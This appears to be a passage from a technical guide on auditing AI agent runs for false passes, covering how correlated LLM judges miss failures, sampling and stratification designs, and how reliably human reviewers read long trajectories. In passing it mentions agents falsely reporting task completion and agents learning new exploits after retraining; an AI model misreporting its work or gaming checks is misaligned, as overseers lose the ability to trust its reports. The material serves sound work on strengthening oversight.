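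Ranking by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error and ranking by total uncertainty removed 8.2, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 11.9 for the difference. At smaller budgets there was no difference. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3 units, about as many as ranking by ignorance. In the model, the judge's prediction was worth about five labels on nearly every pair, so pairs differed almost only in how many labels they already had.

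In a first audit no trajectory has any human labels, so label counts can't help choose among them. Lail finds that when all items have the same amount of evidence, ranking them by ignorance gives nearly the same order as ranking them by total uncertainty. Separating ignorance from total uncertainty could still help if the judge's ignorance varied a lot between kinds of trajectory, but he found no public dataset that would test this. The result is more useful in later rounds, where it suggests that reviewing a new trajectory is a better use of an hour than getting a fourth opinion on one where three reviewers already disagree. However, it comes from short texts with one judge and one prompt, and nobody has 100 human labels for each of 3,000 trajectories.

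When the goal is to correct a judge, human labels are most useful on runs the judge lacks the knowledge to grade. When the goal is to estimate the pool's false-pass rate, an auditor should also sample contested runs more heavily, because every source of variation in the human verdicts adds to the standard error.

The judge's stated confidence was a poor indicator of its errors. On ChaosNLI it averaged above 90 out of 100, although the judge's predictions differed from the actual split in human labels by three times as much as the sampling of annotators could explain. Lail also asked the judge to predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from descriptions of varying quality. Its average confidence was 90.9 when it had no information about a die, but 14.8 when it had a strong description and its predictions were almost exactly right. Choosing the low-confidence dice for labeling did no better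 than choosing dice at random.

There is some evidence that people also disagree about the cases that split the judges. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether paragraphs from company accounts met particular international accounting rules, then had human analysts label the cases where the models disagreed. On 161 of these cases, which all three analysts labelled, the analysts' agreement (kappa) was 0.39. They didn't label any cases where the models agreed, so we don't know whether they would have agreed more on those.

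### Failures that every judge misses

If all 200 reviews in the worked pool go to the 1,000 disagreements, reviewers find about 20 false passes. Each disagreement has a 1 in 5 chance of selection, so the estimated total among the disagreements is 100, with a standard error of about 19. The other 200 false passes in the pool, including the 120 among the highest-reward runs, have no chance of review because both judges passed them.

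The size of this blind spot depends on how often judges make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each pass 30% of bad runs. If their errors were independent, the second judge would fail 70% of the first judge's false passes, so those runs would show up as disagreements. If their errors have correlation r, the second judge also passes a fraction 0.3 + 0.7r of the first judge's false passes.

Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, which found a dependence between judges of 0.41 to 0.70 among trajectories with the same true outcome and similar length. One pair of judges used the same underlying language model, but the range also covers other pairs. If these figures are read as correlations, the second judge would catch 41% of the false passes in the example at the low end of the range and 21% at the high end. In the worked pool, disagreement marks a third of them,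 which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

A judge built on a different model probably helps, though the evidence is weak. On all three of Han and Kim's datasets, three Claude models agreed with each other more than three small models from different companies did. But the groups also differed in model size, so sharing a company may not be why the Claude models agreed more.

A larger panel doesn't remove the need for random human labels either. If three judges made independent mistakes, the pattern of their agreements would be enough to work out the true success rate without human labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated this method with judges whose errors were dependent, and its average error rose from 0.0085 to 0.0343 as the dependence rose to 0.231. The average error of an audit of a random 10% of episodes stayed between 0.0062 and 0.0096. They recommend the random audit as the default,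 and the panel as a check on how much the conclusions depend on assumptions.

Judges that agree can still be wrong. Han and Kim found the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most and had a language model rewrite them more clearly, without using human labels. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, this raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.069. Alpha measures agreement much as kappa does, but works for several judges and for ordered scales. Rewriting the same number of other clauses raised alpha far less.

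The judges' agreement with the experts did not measurably change. Their rank correlation changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On medical conversations and general chat, the gain in consensus fell short of the threshold Han and Kim had set in advance, and agreement with people did not reliably improve. Clarifying a rubric could therefore leave an auditor with fewer disagreements to sample but just as many errors.

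Reviewing only the cases where judges disagree leaves the error rate on unanimous cases unknown. In the accounting project, the three models were unanimous on 11,161 of the 20,000 cases. Akasukpe and colleagues sent all of the other 8,839 to analysts and kept the unanimous cases in the dataset with the models' labels. They state that no human has validated these cases, which make up more than half the dataset.

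Checking a random 200 of the unanimous cases would have added about 2% to the human work. If the analysts had found no errors, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the error rate at 1.5%, or about 170 cases. Twenty errors would have shown that agreement among the models was a poor reason to skip review.

One bad judge can also fill the queue with disagreements. GPT-4.1 labelled 95.5% of the split cases "not complied" and matched the human labels only 18% of the time. This bias probably caused many of the 8,837 splits that the analysts resolved. Before paying for reviews, it makes sense to check how often each judge is the odd one out, and to replace any judge that consistently disagrees with the others in the same direction.

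### Audits that stay valid when judges fail together

Gao and colleagues let the judges influence which items people read without letting them exclude any. Their method, AAELI, handles a stream of items in four steps:

1. Each judge scores the new item.
2. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicts the human verdict and how much it is likely to vary.
3. The program sets the chance of an audit in proportion to the predicted standard deviation of the human verdict, and never below a fixed minimum.
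4. A random draw decides whether a person labels the item, and the weighted result updates a confidence sequence.

Until about 30 labels are available, every item has the same chance.

The proof that the interval is valid relies on the random draw and its known probabilities, so the judges don't have to be unbiased, well calibrated or independent. If every judge passes the same bad run, it can still be drawn, and the auditor's verdict on it then counts with the right weight.

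Gao and colleagues tested this in simulations with three kinds of bad judge. In one, all the judges' scores were too high. In another, the correlation between their errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82. In the third, all the judges scored the same 8% of items wrongly, lowering the score for a feature that should have raised it. The intervals kept their 95% coverage in each case, and AAELI still needed fewer labels than the competing methods.

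AAELI also needed fewer labels than the alternatives in tests on real human labels. To measure how often a DeepSeek model's preferences between two chatbot answers matched people's, AAELI needed about 870 labels for an interval 0.10 wide. The best alternative, Li and colleagues' robust sampling adapted to allow repeated looks, needed about 1,100. On political leaning in news articles and misinformation in headlines, AAELI needed 15% and 17% fewer labels than the best alternative for the same width.

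In all of these tests the rate was between 0.5 and 0.65, so the human verdicts varied much more than they do when 3% of runs are false passes. An interval 0.10 wide would also be useless for a rate of 3%. In the worked pool with a 1% floor, reviewers would find on average only 2 of the 200 false passes that both judges missed, and 13% of audits would find none. The interval stays valid because it is wide enough to allow for that.

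The method also assumes that the human labels contain no errors. This is a strong assumption for an audit that concentrates on disputed runs, because the accounting analysts often disagreed about cases on which the models had disagreed.

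## Comparing the rules at the same budget and mixing them

In the example pool, the two rules that find the most false passes in 200 reviews give no estimate of how common false passes are. The table compares the rules at that budget.

| Rule | False passes found, on average | Standard error of the overall rate (points) | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6 | 1.21 | Rare kinds of failure: one that affects 1 run in 1,000 turns up in 18% of audits |
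| Proportional quotas by task type | 6 | 1.20 | The same rare kinds |
| Neyman quotas by task type | 7 | 1.14 | The same rare kinds |
| Top 1,000 by reward only | 24 | No estimate for the pool | The 180 false passes with lower rewards |
| Disagreements only | 20 | No estimate for the pool | The 200 false passes that both judges passed |
| Disagreements, with at least a 1% chance for every run | 13 | 1.44 | All but about 2 of the 200 that both judges passed |

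The targeted rules find three or four times as many false passes as a random sample because the invented rates favour them. *EviSearch* (2026) gives a measured example from another field. Its agents extract clinical trial results into a table, and a human reviews the cells on which the agents disagree. Those cells made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised the table's accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of random cells would have raised it only to 93.0%.

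The other 60% of the errors were outside the queue. When reviewers also checked every cell that both agents had left empty, accuracy rose to 98.0%, but they had to read 63% of the table. About 6% of those empty cells were wrong, and these errors had gone unnoticed because the agents agreed.

A sample can also estimate the failure rate accurately and still miss many of the failures. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% with five responses per prompt and 7.54% with 150. But the five-response sample found only 771 prompts that could produce an unsafe response, while the 150-response sample found 1,554.

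### Splitting the reviews across three regions

An auditor who needs both an estimate and examples can treat the three regions of the worked example's pool as strata and set a quota for each. A run that ranks in the top 1,000 by reward and also has judges who disagree counts only as a top-reward run, so no run has two chances of selection.

Take quotas of 60 top-reward runs, 60 disagreements and 80 runs from the rest. On average, reviewers find

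60 × 0.12 + 60 × 0.10 + 80 × 0.01 = 7.2 + 6.0 + 0.8 = 14

false passes. The regions make up 10%, 10% and 80% of the pool, so the standard error of the overall rate is

√(0.1² × 0.12 × 0.88 / 60 + 0.1² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 60 + 0.8² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 80)
= √(0.0000176 + 0.0000150 + 0.0000792) = 0.0106,

or 1.06 points, ignoring the small correction for the unread share of the pool. The design finds more than twice as many false passes as random sampling and also estimates their rate more precisely.

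Most of the remaining error comes from the 8,000 unremarkable runs. They contain 27% of the false passes but contribute 71% of the squared standard error, because each false pass found there stands for 100 runs. If reviewers find 7, 6 and 1 false passes in the three regions, the estimate is 0.1 × 7/60 + 0.1 × 6/60 + 0.8 × 1/80 = 3.2%. Without the one false pass from the unremarkable runs, it would be 2.2%.

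The next table compares this mix with four others. The third column gives the number of random reviews that would estimate the rate equally well. The last column gives the standard error if the signals were worthless and all three regions had a false-pass rate of 3%.

| Quotas (top reward / disagreement / rest) | False passes found | Standard error (points) | Equivalent random reviews | Standard error if the signals are worthless |
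|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 / 160 (proportional) | 6 | 1.17 | 212 | 1.21 |
| 46 / 42 / 112 (Neyman) | 11 | 1.00 | 288 | 1.34 |
| 60 / 60 / 80 | 14 | 1.06 | 260 | 1.56 |
| 75 / 75 / 50 | 17 | 1.24 | 190 | 1.95 |
| 90 / 90 / 20 | 20 | 1.84 | 86 | 3.06 |

If the auditor starts from the Neyman quotas and moves 32 reviews out of the rest, the audit finds 3 more false passes and the standard error rises by only 0.06 points. Moving another 60 reviews finds 6 more false passes but adds 0.78 points. An auditor who wants many examples without a worse estimate than random sampling would give could reasonably stop at quotas of 75/75/50, which find nearly three times as many false passes as random sampling with about the same standard error.

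The 90/90/20 mix can also understate its own uncertainty. In 82% of such audits, the 20 reviews from the rest contain no false pass, so the calculated standard error includes no uncertainty from the rest, and the estimate averages about 2.2%. Twenty clean reviews are compatible with a false-pass rate of up to 14% there, or about 1,100 of the 8,000 runs. With 80 clean reviews, the limit is 3.7%, or about 290 runs.

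The last column is a reason to rely on reward and disagreement less than the rates seem to justify. If these signals turn out to be unrelated to false passes, every mix finds 6 false passes, and the mixes that rely more on the signals give worse estimates.

### The same trade-off in tax audits

The closest measured case comes from tax enforcement. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate unpaid tax and spot new forms of non-compliance. To collect money, it separately audits returns that look suspicious. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could do both jobs.

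The comparison replayed the random-sample data from 2006 to 2014. For each year, a selection rule chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000, was given the amount of tax each had understated, and then estimated the average understatement for all taxpayers. The table gives results for five of the rules. Bias is the estimate's average error, and spread is the standard deviation of that error, both as a percentage of the true value.

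| Selection rule | Understated tax found | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted understatement only, estimate from the prediction model | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 10% at random, estimate from the prediction model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 10% at random, estimate from those audits alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
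| Random draws weighted towards risky returns | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Setting aside a tenth of the audits for random selection reduced the money found by about 5%, which was within the experiment's noise, and cut the bias by more than half. But 60 random audits a year were too few to give a usable estimate on their own. The last rule worked better because all its audits contributed to the estimate. It sorted returns into bins by predicted risk, drew risky bins more often, picked a return at random within the bin and weighted each result by its selection probability. Henderson and colleagues could also set a minimum chance for every bin, which works like the quota for the rest of the pool in the worked example.

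The reported results use the best settings from a search over many, so an agency that had to choose its settings beforehand might do worse. Understated tax also ranges from nothing to very large sums, whereas a trajectory either is a false pass or isn't. The dollar figures therefore don't translate into numbers of false passes, although the direction of the trade-off should be the same.

### A direct comparison on agent trajectories

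In their τ-bench study, Chen and colleagues used human reviewers to compare rules for selecting agent trajectories. They took three samples of 100: one at random, one of long conversations and one of runs with warning signs, which they call behavioural signals. Simple rules detected these signals without calling a model, by looking for things like a request to speak to a human, near-identical replies or failed tool calls.

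The three annotators, working blind, marked a trajectory as informative if something specific in it pointed to at least one likely way for a developer to improve the agent. The majority decided each case. Strong successes could qualify as well as failures, so the share of informative trajectories is not a failure rate, let alone a false-pass rate.

Because the samples contained different numbers of failures, Chen and colleagues also compared the rules separately on runs that the benchmark had scored as failed and as successful:

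| Selection rule | Informative, all runs | Informative, failed runs | Informative, successful runs | Informative, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 75.7% | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| Long conversations | 74% | 84.3% | 50.0% | 62.7% |
| Behavioural signals | 82% | 96.2% | 66.7% | 77.6% |

The last column estimates what each rule would have achieved if its sample had the same mix as the random one, 63 successes to 37 failures. For the behavioural signals, this is 0.63 × 66.7% + 0.37 × 96.2% = 77.6%. More than half of the advantage of long conversations over random sampling came from their higher share of failures, but the behavioural signals kept most of their advantage after this adjustment.

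The evidence that the signals beat conversation length is weaker. The overall difference, 82% against 74%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.232). If the two rules were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 23% of the time. Reliably detecting a true gap of that size would take roughly 400 trajectories per rule. Among failed runs alone, the signals did significantly better than length.

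Successful runs matter most in an audit of false passes, since a failed run can't be a false pass. The 100 trajectories chosen by signals included 32 informative successes, and the random 100 included 26. Choosing long conversations did much better than random selection in the overall figures, but those 100 trajectories included only 15 informative successes, because just 30 of them had succeeded.

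In some of the informative successes, the agent completed the task but violated a policy or used tools inefficiently. A strict reviewer might count some of these as false passes, but the annotators didn't judge whether they were.

The three annotators agreed moderately on whether a trajectory was informative (Gwet's AC1 0.477). AC1 corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but is less distorted when one answer is much more common. Each annotator judged between 57% and 74% of trajectories informative. All three agreed that 130 trajectories were informative, and for those they mostly agreed on the main reason too (AC1 0.829).

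The gains also varied by domain. In the airline tasks, annotators found 86% to 96% of trajectories informative whichever rule chose them, so there was little room for improvement. In the retail tasks, the share was 35% for random sampling, 66% for long conversations and 78% for the signals.

Chen and colleagues tested neither high-reward nor disagreement sampling, so their results don't show how those two rules compare. They designed the signals they were testing. The customers in τ-bench are language models, which may show frustration less often than real people. Chen and colleagues add that the signals will miss a run that reads fluently and behaves normally but is factually wrong.

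### Whether to spend labels on a pilot

The best quotas depend on false-pass rates, which nobody knows beforehand but a pilot could measure. In the worked pool, the correct Neyman quotas across the three regions are worth 88 more random reviews, or 44 hours at 30 minutes each.

A small pilot measures rare failures very badly. Suppose the auditor first reviews ten runs from each region. In 90% of such pilots, the auditor finds no false pass among the ten runs from the third region, the rest. The observed variation there is zero, so the Neyman formula gives that region no further reviews. If the remaining 170 reviews are split equally between the other two regions, the final quotas are 95/95/10 and the standard error is 2.6 points, more than twice that of a random sample.

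Economists have studied this problem in experiments where a pilot helps decide how many people to put in the treatment and control groups. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that a pilot of fixed size can leave the Neyman split less precise than an equal split, however large the main experiment is. This happens when outcomes vary by similar amounts in both groups or when a few extreme values account for much of the variation. The second case applies to verdicts on rare false passes, since nearly all are 0 and a few are 1.

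One simulation in *TS-Neyman* had five strata with error rates from 2% to 35% and budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels. Quotas set from a small pilot gave 3.8 to 38 times the squared error of quotas set from the true rates, while equal quotas gave about 1.4 to 1.5 times that error. In a test on a classifier's errors on real online comments, the pilot-based quotas gave 1.3 times the ideal squared error with 100 labels and 15.7 times with 2,000. The ratio probably grew because strata that had looked clean in the pilot received hardly any of the extra labels.

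*When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) proposes a rule that uses the pilot to compute a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation, rather than relying on a single estimate. With two groups, the rule applies the Neyman formula to the midpoints of the intervals. Wide intervals keep the split close to equal, and the split moves away from equal only as the pilot data narrow them.

The midpoint formula extends roughly to the worked pool. If ten reviews per region find one false pass among the top-reward runs, one among the disagreements and none in the rest, the midpoints of the standard deviations are about 0.27, 0.27 and 0.23. The quotas are then 23, 23 and 154 reviews, almost the same as under proportional allocation. These quotas avoid the disaster, but the auditor has learned almost nothing from the pilot about how to divide the budget.

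For a budget of n observations, Yamin recommends a pilot of about n^(2/3), or 34 when n is 200. A random pilot of 34 from the worked example's pool contains one false pass on average, and 36% of such pilots contain none. In his simulations of field experiments, quotas taken directly from a pilot of 30 increased the variance by 72% on average in the stratified design, compared with at most 5.6% for balanced assignment. Even with 500 pilot observations, his cautious rule achieved 47% of the possible gain in that design.

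An auditor could instead adjust the quotas after every label. The method in *TS-Neyman* draws a plausible standard deviation for each stratum from the range that fits its labels so far, then assigns the next review to the stratum where it would reduce the error most if those values were true. A stratum with few labels has a wide range, so it keeps getting reviews. In the simulation with five strata, the squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal.

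Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, mix in a random share explicitly. They divide each audit's selection probability between two parts:

chance of drawing a stratum = ε × its share of the unread items + (1 − ε) × its Neyman share,

where ε is the random share and the Neyman share uses error rates predicted from the labels so far. With ε at 0.3 and the true rates of the worked pool, the quotas would be about 38/36/126 and the standard error 1.02 points, compared with 1.00 for pure Neyman quotas. If the signals were worthless, the standard error would be 1.28 instead of 1.34.

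Lin and colleagues tested the method on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya whose species labels experts had already checked. It needed a median of 603 expert reviews to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, with an interval that allows continuous checking, compared with 814 for random sampling. On three public datasets, it reduced the number of reviews by 19%, 9% and 4%. Lin and colleagues note that the reduction is smaller when uncertainty is similar across strata.

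A 200-review audit finds too few false passes to guide these adaptive methods well, so a team with that budget is better off setting cautious quotas in advance. One reason to start with proportional quotas, from Choi and colleagues, is that they minimise an error bound that holds whatever the true rates are.

A first batch is still useful for learning things that take few labels, such as how long a review takes for each task type, whether the instructions make sense, and whether the judge's output is in the right format. If the auditor drew the runs at random, the labels also count towards the final estimate, so the batch adds little extra work.

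### Dividing the budget round by round

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, offer practical advice on evaluating AI products, based on experience rather than a controlled test. They rank selection methods from exploratory to targeted, with random sampling at one end and negative user feedback at the other. Their advice is to explore first, rely more on signals as they learn what goes wrong, and keep some random traces in every batch. The calculations and studies above support much the same order of work:

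1. Decide what the audit has to deliver. If the overall rate must be at least as precise as a random sample would make it, about 50 of the 200 reviews have to go to runs that no signal picks out. If the result feeds into another number, errors that would change that number deserve more reviews. In the Kenyan records, wrong labels inflated a biodiversity score from 4.94 to 8.16. Lin and colleagues needed 36% to 71% fewer reviews than random sampling when they sent experts to the records most likely to change scores of this kind.

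2. Make the first batch random. A hundred random reviews of the worked pool find three false passes on average, and only 5% of such batches find none. If reviewers find almost nothing, Husain and Shankar suggest, in *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?* (2025), writing test queries that deliberately strain the agent's instructions.

3. Add targeted shares as the signals prove themselves. The second batch of 100 could have quotas of 30/30/40. If reviewers find 4 false passes among the 30 top-reward runs, after 3 among the 100 random runs, a gap that large would occur about 5% of the time if the two groups had the same rate. That is enough to keep the top-reward quota, but not to triple it. Confirmed false passes can themselves become a signal. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed, and the top tenth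 contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth for one model and 1.7 times as many for the other.

4. Keep a random share in every batch. Signals lead reviewers to failures like the ones somebody has already thought of, so the random share is the only part of the audit that can uncover a fluent, normal-looking run with a wrong answer that both judges passed. It also gives the auditor a rate to compare the signals with. In the second batch above, the 40 reviews from the rest do this work for the runs that no signal picks out.

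5. Record how each run was chosen. The log should hold the batch, the region, the selection probability and the seed. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares the software that runs agents, does this for a sample of 80 runs from each combination of model and software. It takes 20 runs with full credit and 60 without, spreads them over task types and keeps every run's inclusion probability. The proportions suit a study of why agents fail. An audit of false passes would reverse them.

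6. Combine the batches with weights fixed in advance. If the first 100 reviews are random and the second 100 follow the 30/30/40 split, the auditor can estimate the rate from each batch separately and average the two. Reviewers would find about 10 false passes, and the standard error would be 1.13 points. With 60/60/80 from the start, they would find 14 and the standard error would be 1.06. That difference is the price of checking the signals before relying on them.

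7. Re-examine the split after each round, and change it only for later batches. If the random share contains a false pass that no signal flagged, the auditor can look for a feature that would have caught it and make that feature a new region. The old rates become only a rough guide if the developers retrain the agent, because it may have stopped using one exploit and learned another. A region that no longer yields more false passes per review than the random share should lose its extra reviews, even if it did well in the first round.

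## How reliably people can audit a long trajectory

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer's verdict is correct. But reviewers can be wrong, especially when the record is too long to read in the time they have.

### How much there is to read

For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. The average run has 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, or about 49,000 words at 0.75 words per token. Reading it would take about 3.4 hours at 240 words per minute, a normal pace for ordinary prose.

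| Failed search run | Tokens | Time to read in full |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 39,400 | 2.1 hours |
| Average | 65,100 | 3.4 hours |
| 90th percentile | 152,000 | 7.9 hours |
| Longest | 476,600 | 25 hours |

At 3.4 hours each, 200 reviews would take 680 hours. The 100 hours in the worked example would pay for about 30.

Reviewers in practice spend much less time than this. In the study by Pisupati and colleagues, reviewers needed 30 minutes to check flagged errors in a coding run, which is the figure used in the worked example, and 20 minutes for a customer-service run. At the pace above, a reviewer can read about 9,600 tokens in 30 minutes, or 15% of the average search run. The customer-service and coding runs were probably shorter, so their reviewers may have read a larger share. But a reviewer with 30 minutes for a search run would have to skim it.

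A long trajectory is hard to skim safely. Tool output, mostly web pages and search results, makes up 49,100 of the 65,100 tokens, and a reviewer who read only the agent's reasoning would finish in about 48 minutes. But in a quarter of the failed runs, the correct answer appeared word for word in the text the agent retrieved, and in 83% of those cases it appeared at or before the step where the run went wrong. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since a short answer such as a year can appear on many pages. In the others, the agent had the answer and mishandled it, and its reasoning could look sound to someone who hadn't seen the page.

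Reading only the end also misses a lot. Annotators marked the earliest step that established each failure. That step was in the last third of the run in 46% of cases and was the final answer in only 17%.

Errors can also stay hidden for a long time. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, annotated 619 failed runs by agents that operate desktop computers and found that the median error became visible 17 steps after the step that caused it. In one run, a user asked for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a restaurant chain. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3 but carried on. The error became visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

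The gap is larger in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs assembled to study the causes of failure. The runs average 156 steps, and the median run continued for 48 steps after the error that decided its outcome. In one run, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly room prices as the price of a two-night stay. A later check corrected the food and activity budget but left the lodging total wrong. A reviewer who sees that correction has some reason to trust the result.

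All of these runs had already failed a test or an automatic check. The judge missed the error in a false pass, so that error may be harder to see.

### Agreement depends on the question

One way to measure reliability is to have several people read the same trajectory independently and compare their answers. How much they agree varies widely with the question they are asked.

| Question | Material | Agreement |
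|---|---|---|
| Does the response contain a known shortcut? (Wang and colleagues) | 120 single responses | Weighted kappa 0.87 |
| Is the judge's criticism correct? (Pisupati and colleagues) | 15 agent runs | Krippendorff's alpha 0.78 |
| Would this run help a developer? (Chen and colleagues) | 300 customer-service runs | Gwet's AC1 0.48 |
| Which step caused the failure? (Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*) | Customer-service runs, 29 steps on average | Fleiss' kappa 0.91 |
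| Same question (Qi and colleagues) | Coding runs, 120 steps on average | Fleiss' kappa 0.67 |
| Same question (Zhang and colleagues) | Mixed runs, 156 steps on average | 40% of pairs chose the same step |

These measures correct for chance in different ways, and the one in the last row doesn't correct for it at all, so the table gives only a rough ordering. It does suggest that people agree well when they know what to look for. The labellers in the first row were checking for one named feature, and those in the second were given a specific criticism.

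Finding the step that caused a failure is harder because long runs contain many mistakes. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs from earlier collections. They found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, but only one in each run was decisive. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331. This also matters when auditing for false passes, because a reviewer may reject a run for a mistake the agent later fixed.

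The same team then measured agreement on new collections from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and SWE-bench Pro, a set of long coding tasks. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was 0.91 on τ²-bench and 0.67 on SWE-bench Pro. Length may explain part of the difference, but the coding runs also require reviewers to understand unfamiliar software.

The 22 reviewers in the study by Zhang and colleagues were graduate students in computer science, and the team had refined the procedure with them on 100 trajectories. In the main round, 294 trajectories went to more than one reviewer, which gave 310 pairs of labels. The two reviewers blamed the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Counting answers within five steps as a match raises agreement only to 50.3%. Reviewers therefore tended either to find the same error or to blame a quite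 different part of the run, and their disagreements were mostly not about exactly where an error began.

They agreed more often, in 66.1% of pairs, about which role in the workflow was responsible, such as the planner or the agent that books hotels. But there are few roles to choose from, and always naming the most common one for each type of task would match the final labels about 40% of the time.

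The best automatic auditor that Zhang and colleagues tested found the exact step in 24.1% of runs. This looks less poor given that two trained people choose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

### How exclusions raise the figures

Annotators agreed much more on the coding runs labelled by Qi and colleagues than on the mixed runs, even though both are long. Two people guessing among 120 steps would rarely pick the same one, so a kappa of 0.67 means that roughly two thirds of pairs named the same step.

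Part of the gap could come from dropping runs on which no two annotators agreed. Qi and colleagues kept a label only if at least two of the three annotators had chosen it, and 8.1% of the coding runs had no such label. Pairwise agreement on those runs is zero, so removing them raises the average. If the 0.67 covers only the remaining runs, agreement across all the coding runs would be about 0.67 × 0.919 = 0.62. That is still well above 40%, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as the kind of task or the reviewers' training.

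The more runs a study excludes because reviewers disagreed, the more its measured agreement rises. If a study drops a quarter of its runs because no two reviewers agreed on them, pairwise agreement rises from 60% to 80%, although the reviewers are no more reliable.

Liang and colleagues started with 1,674 runs that an automatic evaluator had marked wrong and kept 1,243, dropping about a quarter. Their annotators discarded runs in which the evaluator was mistaken or the question was flawed, but also runs in which several errors were equally to blame or the decisive evidence was missing from the record. Accuracy measured on this collection therefore applies to the clearer cases. Only one person labelled each remaining run, so the study can't show how often two people would agree.

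An auditor can't discard the unclear cases in this way, any more than reviewers of a random sample can skip the hard ones.

### Verdicts with several criteria

Agreement also falls when a single verdict depends on several judgements. To check an automatic grader, Liang and colleagues had a person independently judge 872 requirements that 200 proposed repairs were supposed to meet. The grader and the person agreed on 91.6% of the individual requirements but on 82.5% of the verdicts for whole repairs. A repair passed only if it met all of its requirements, usually four or five, so a disagreement on one requirement could change the verdict.

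This comparison is between a model and a person, but the arithmetic would be similar for two people. If a run must reach the right result, follow the policy and avoid needless actions to be accepted, reviewers who mostly agree on each criterion will agree less often on whether to accept the run.

Reports sometimes give only the agreement between a model and people, which is little evidence of how reliable the people are. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, labelled 225 runs by teams of agents that handle industrial maintenance questions. Human reviewers, who couldn't see the model judge's answers, found at least one unsupported or out-of-role claim or action in 68% of the runs, and the judge found one in 79%. The two agreed on roughly four fifths of the runs (kappa 0.456), but without a second set of human labels we can't tell how many of the disagreements were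 the reviewers' mistakes.

### Whether the agreed answer is right

Two reviewers can agree and still both be wrong, for example because the same error message caught their attention. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested step labels without relying on a reader's opinion. They restarted a coding agent from intermediate points of its own failed runs and measured how often it went on to succeed:

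1. They replayed the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment. If the output differed from the record, they dropped the run.
2. They gave the agent the recorded messages up to the chosen step and let it continue with the number of steps it had left.
3. They ran the task's own tests on the result.
4. They repeated this at least eight times from each of a series of points, and more often where the success rate fell sharply.

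If an agent succeeds in 60% of restarts from step 20 but 10% of restarts from step 21, the run went wrong at step 21, even if a reader disagrees. Shen and colleagues measured the success rate along 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 restarts per run.

A person with a software-engineering background then read 30 of these failed runs and 10 successful ones, without knowing the outcomes, and marked the first mistake they found in each. They marked a step in 23 of the failed runs. In 18 of the 23, the marked step came after the largest drop in the chance of success, and in 10 of those 18 the chance had already fallen below 15%. Only two of the marked steps were within the interval where the largest drop occurred. Shen and colleagues measured the chance of success just before and just after ten of the marked steps, and it did not fall at five of them. In total, 83% of the labels were either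 too late or at a step that did not measurably reduce the chance of success.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, labelled the same 40 runs from the same pages and agreed with the person on 15 of the 30 failed runs, more than either agreed with any other model. Yet 89% of its labels had the same problem. An auditor who saw only this agreement could easily have taken it as a sign that both were right.

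The reader was not necessarily wrong, though, for three reasons. First, the method compares each step with what the same agent would usually do. If an agent misreads a certain file nine times out of ten, its chance of success is already low before it opens the file, so misreading it lowers that chance only slightly. A reader who marks that step has still found a real mistake. Second, the measurements are noisy. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, a true drop of 10 percentage points would show up as no drop more than a quarter of the time. Third, this was one person reading 30 failed runs, all on tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts.

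### What reviewer errors do to the estimate

An auditor looking for false passes only needs to decide whether to accept a run, not find the step that went wrong. The most relevant result is therefore that the reader found no mistake in 7 of the 30 failed runs (23%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 10% to 42%). The reader could not run the tests, and presumably would have accepted these runs in an audit. The reader also marked a mistake in one of the ten successful runs, though the agent may have made a real mistake there and later repaired it.

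Reviewers distort the estimated failure rate when they miss false passes and when they reject good runs, just as a judge's errors distort a pass rate. Suppose the judge passed every run in the worked pool. If reviewers miss 23% of the 300 false passes and make no other errors, a full review would find 231 and give a rate of 2.3% instead of 3%. If they also wrongly reject 2% of the good runs, that adds 194 rejections and raises the measured rate to 4.3%, and 46% of the runs they call false passes are good.

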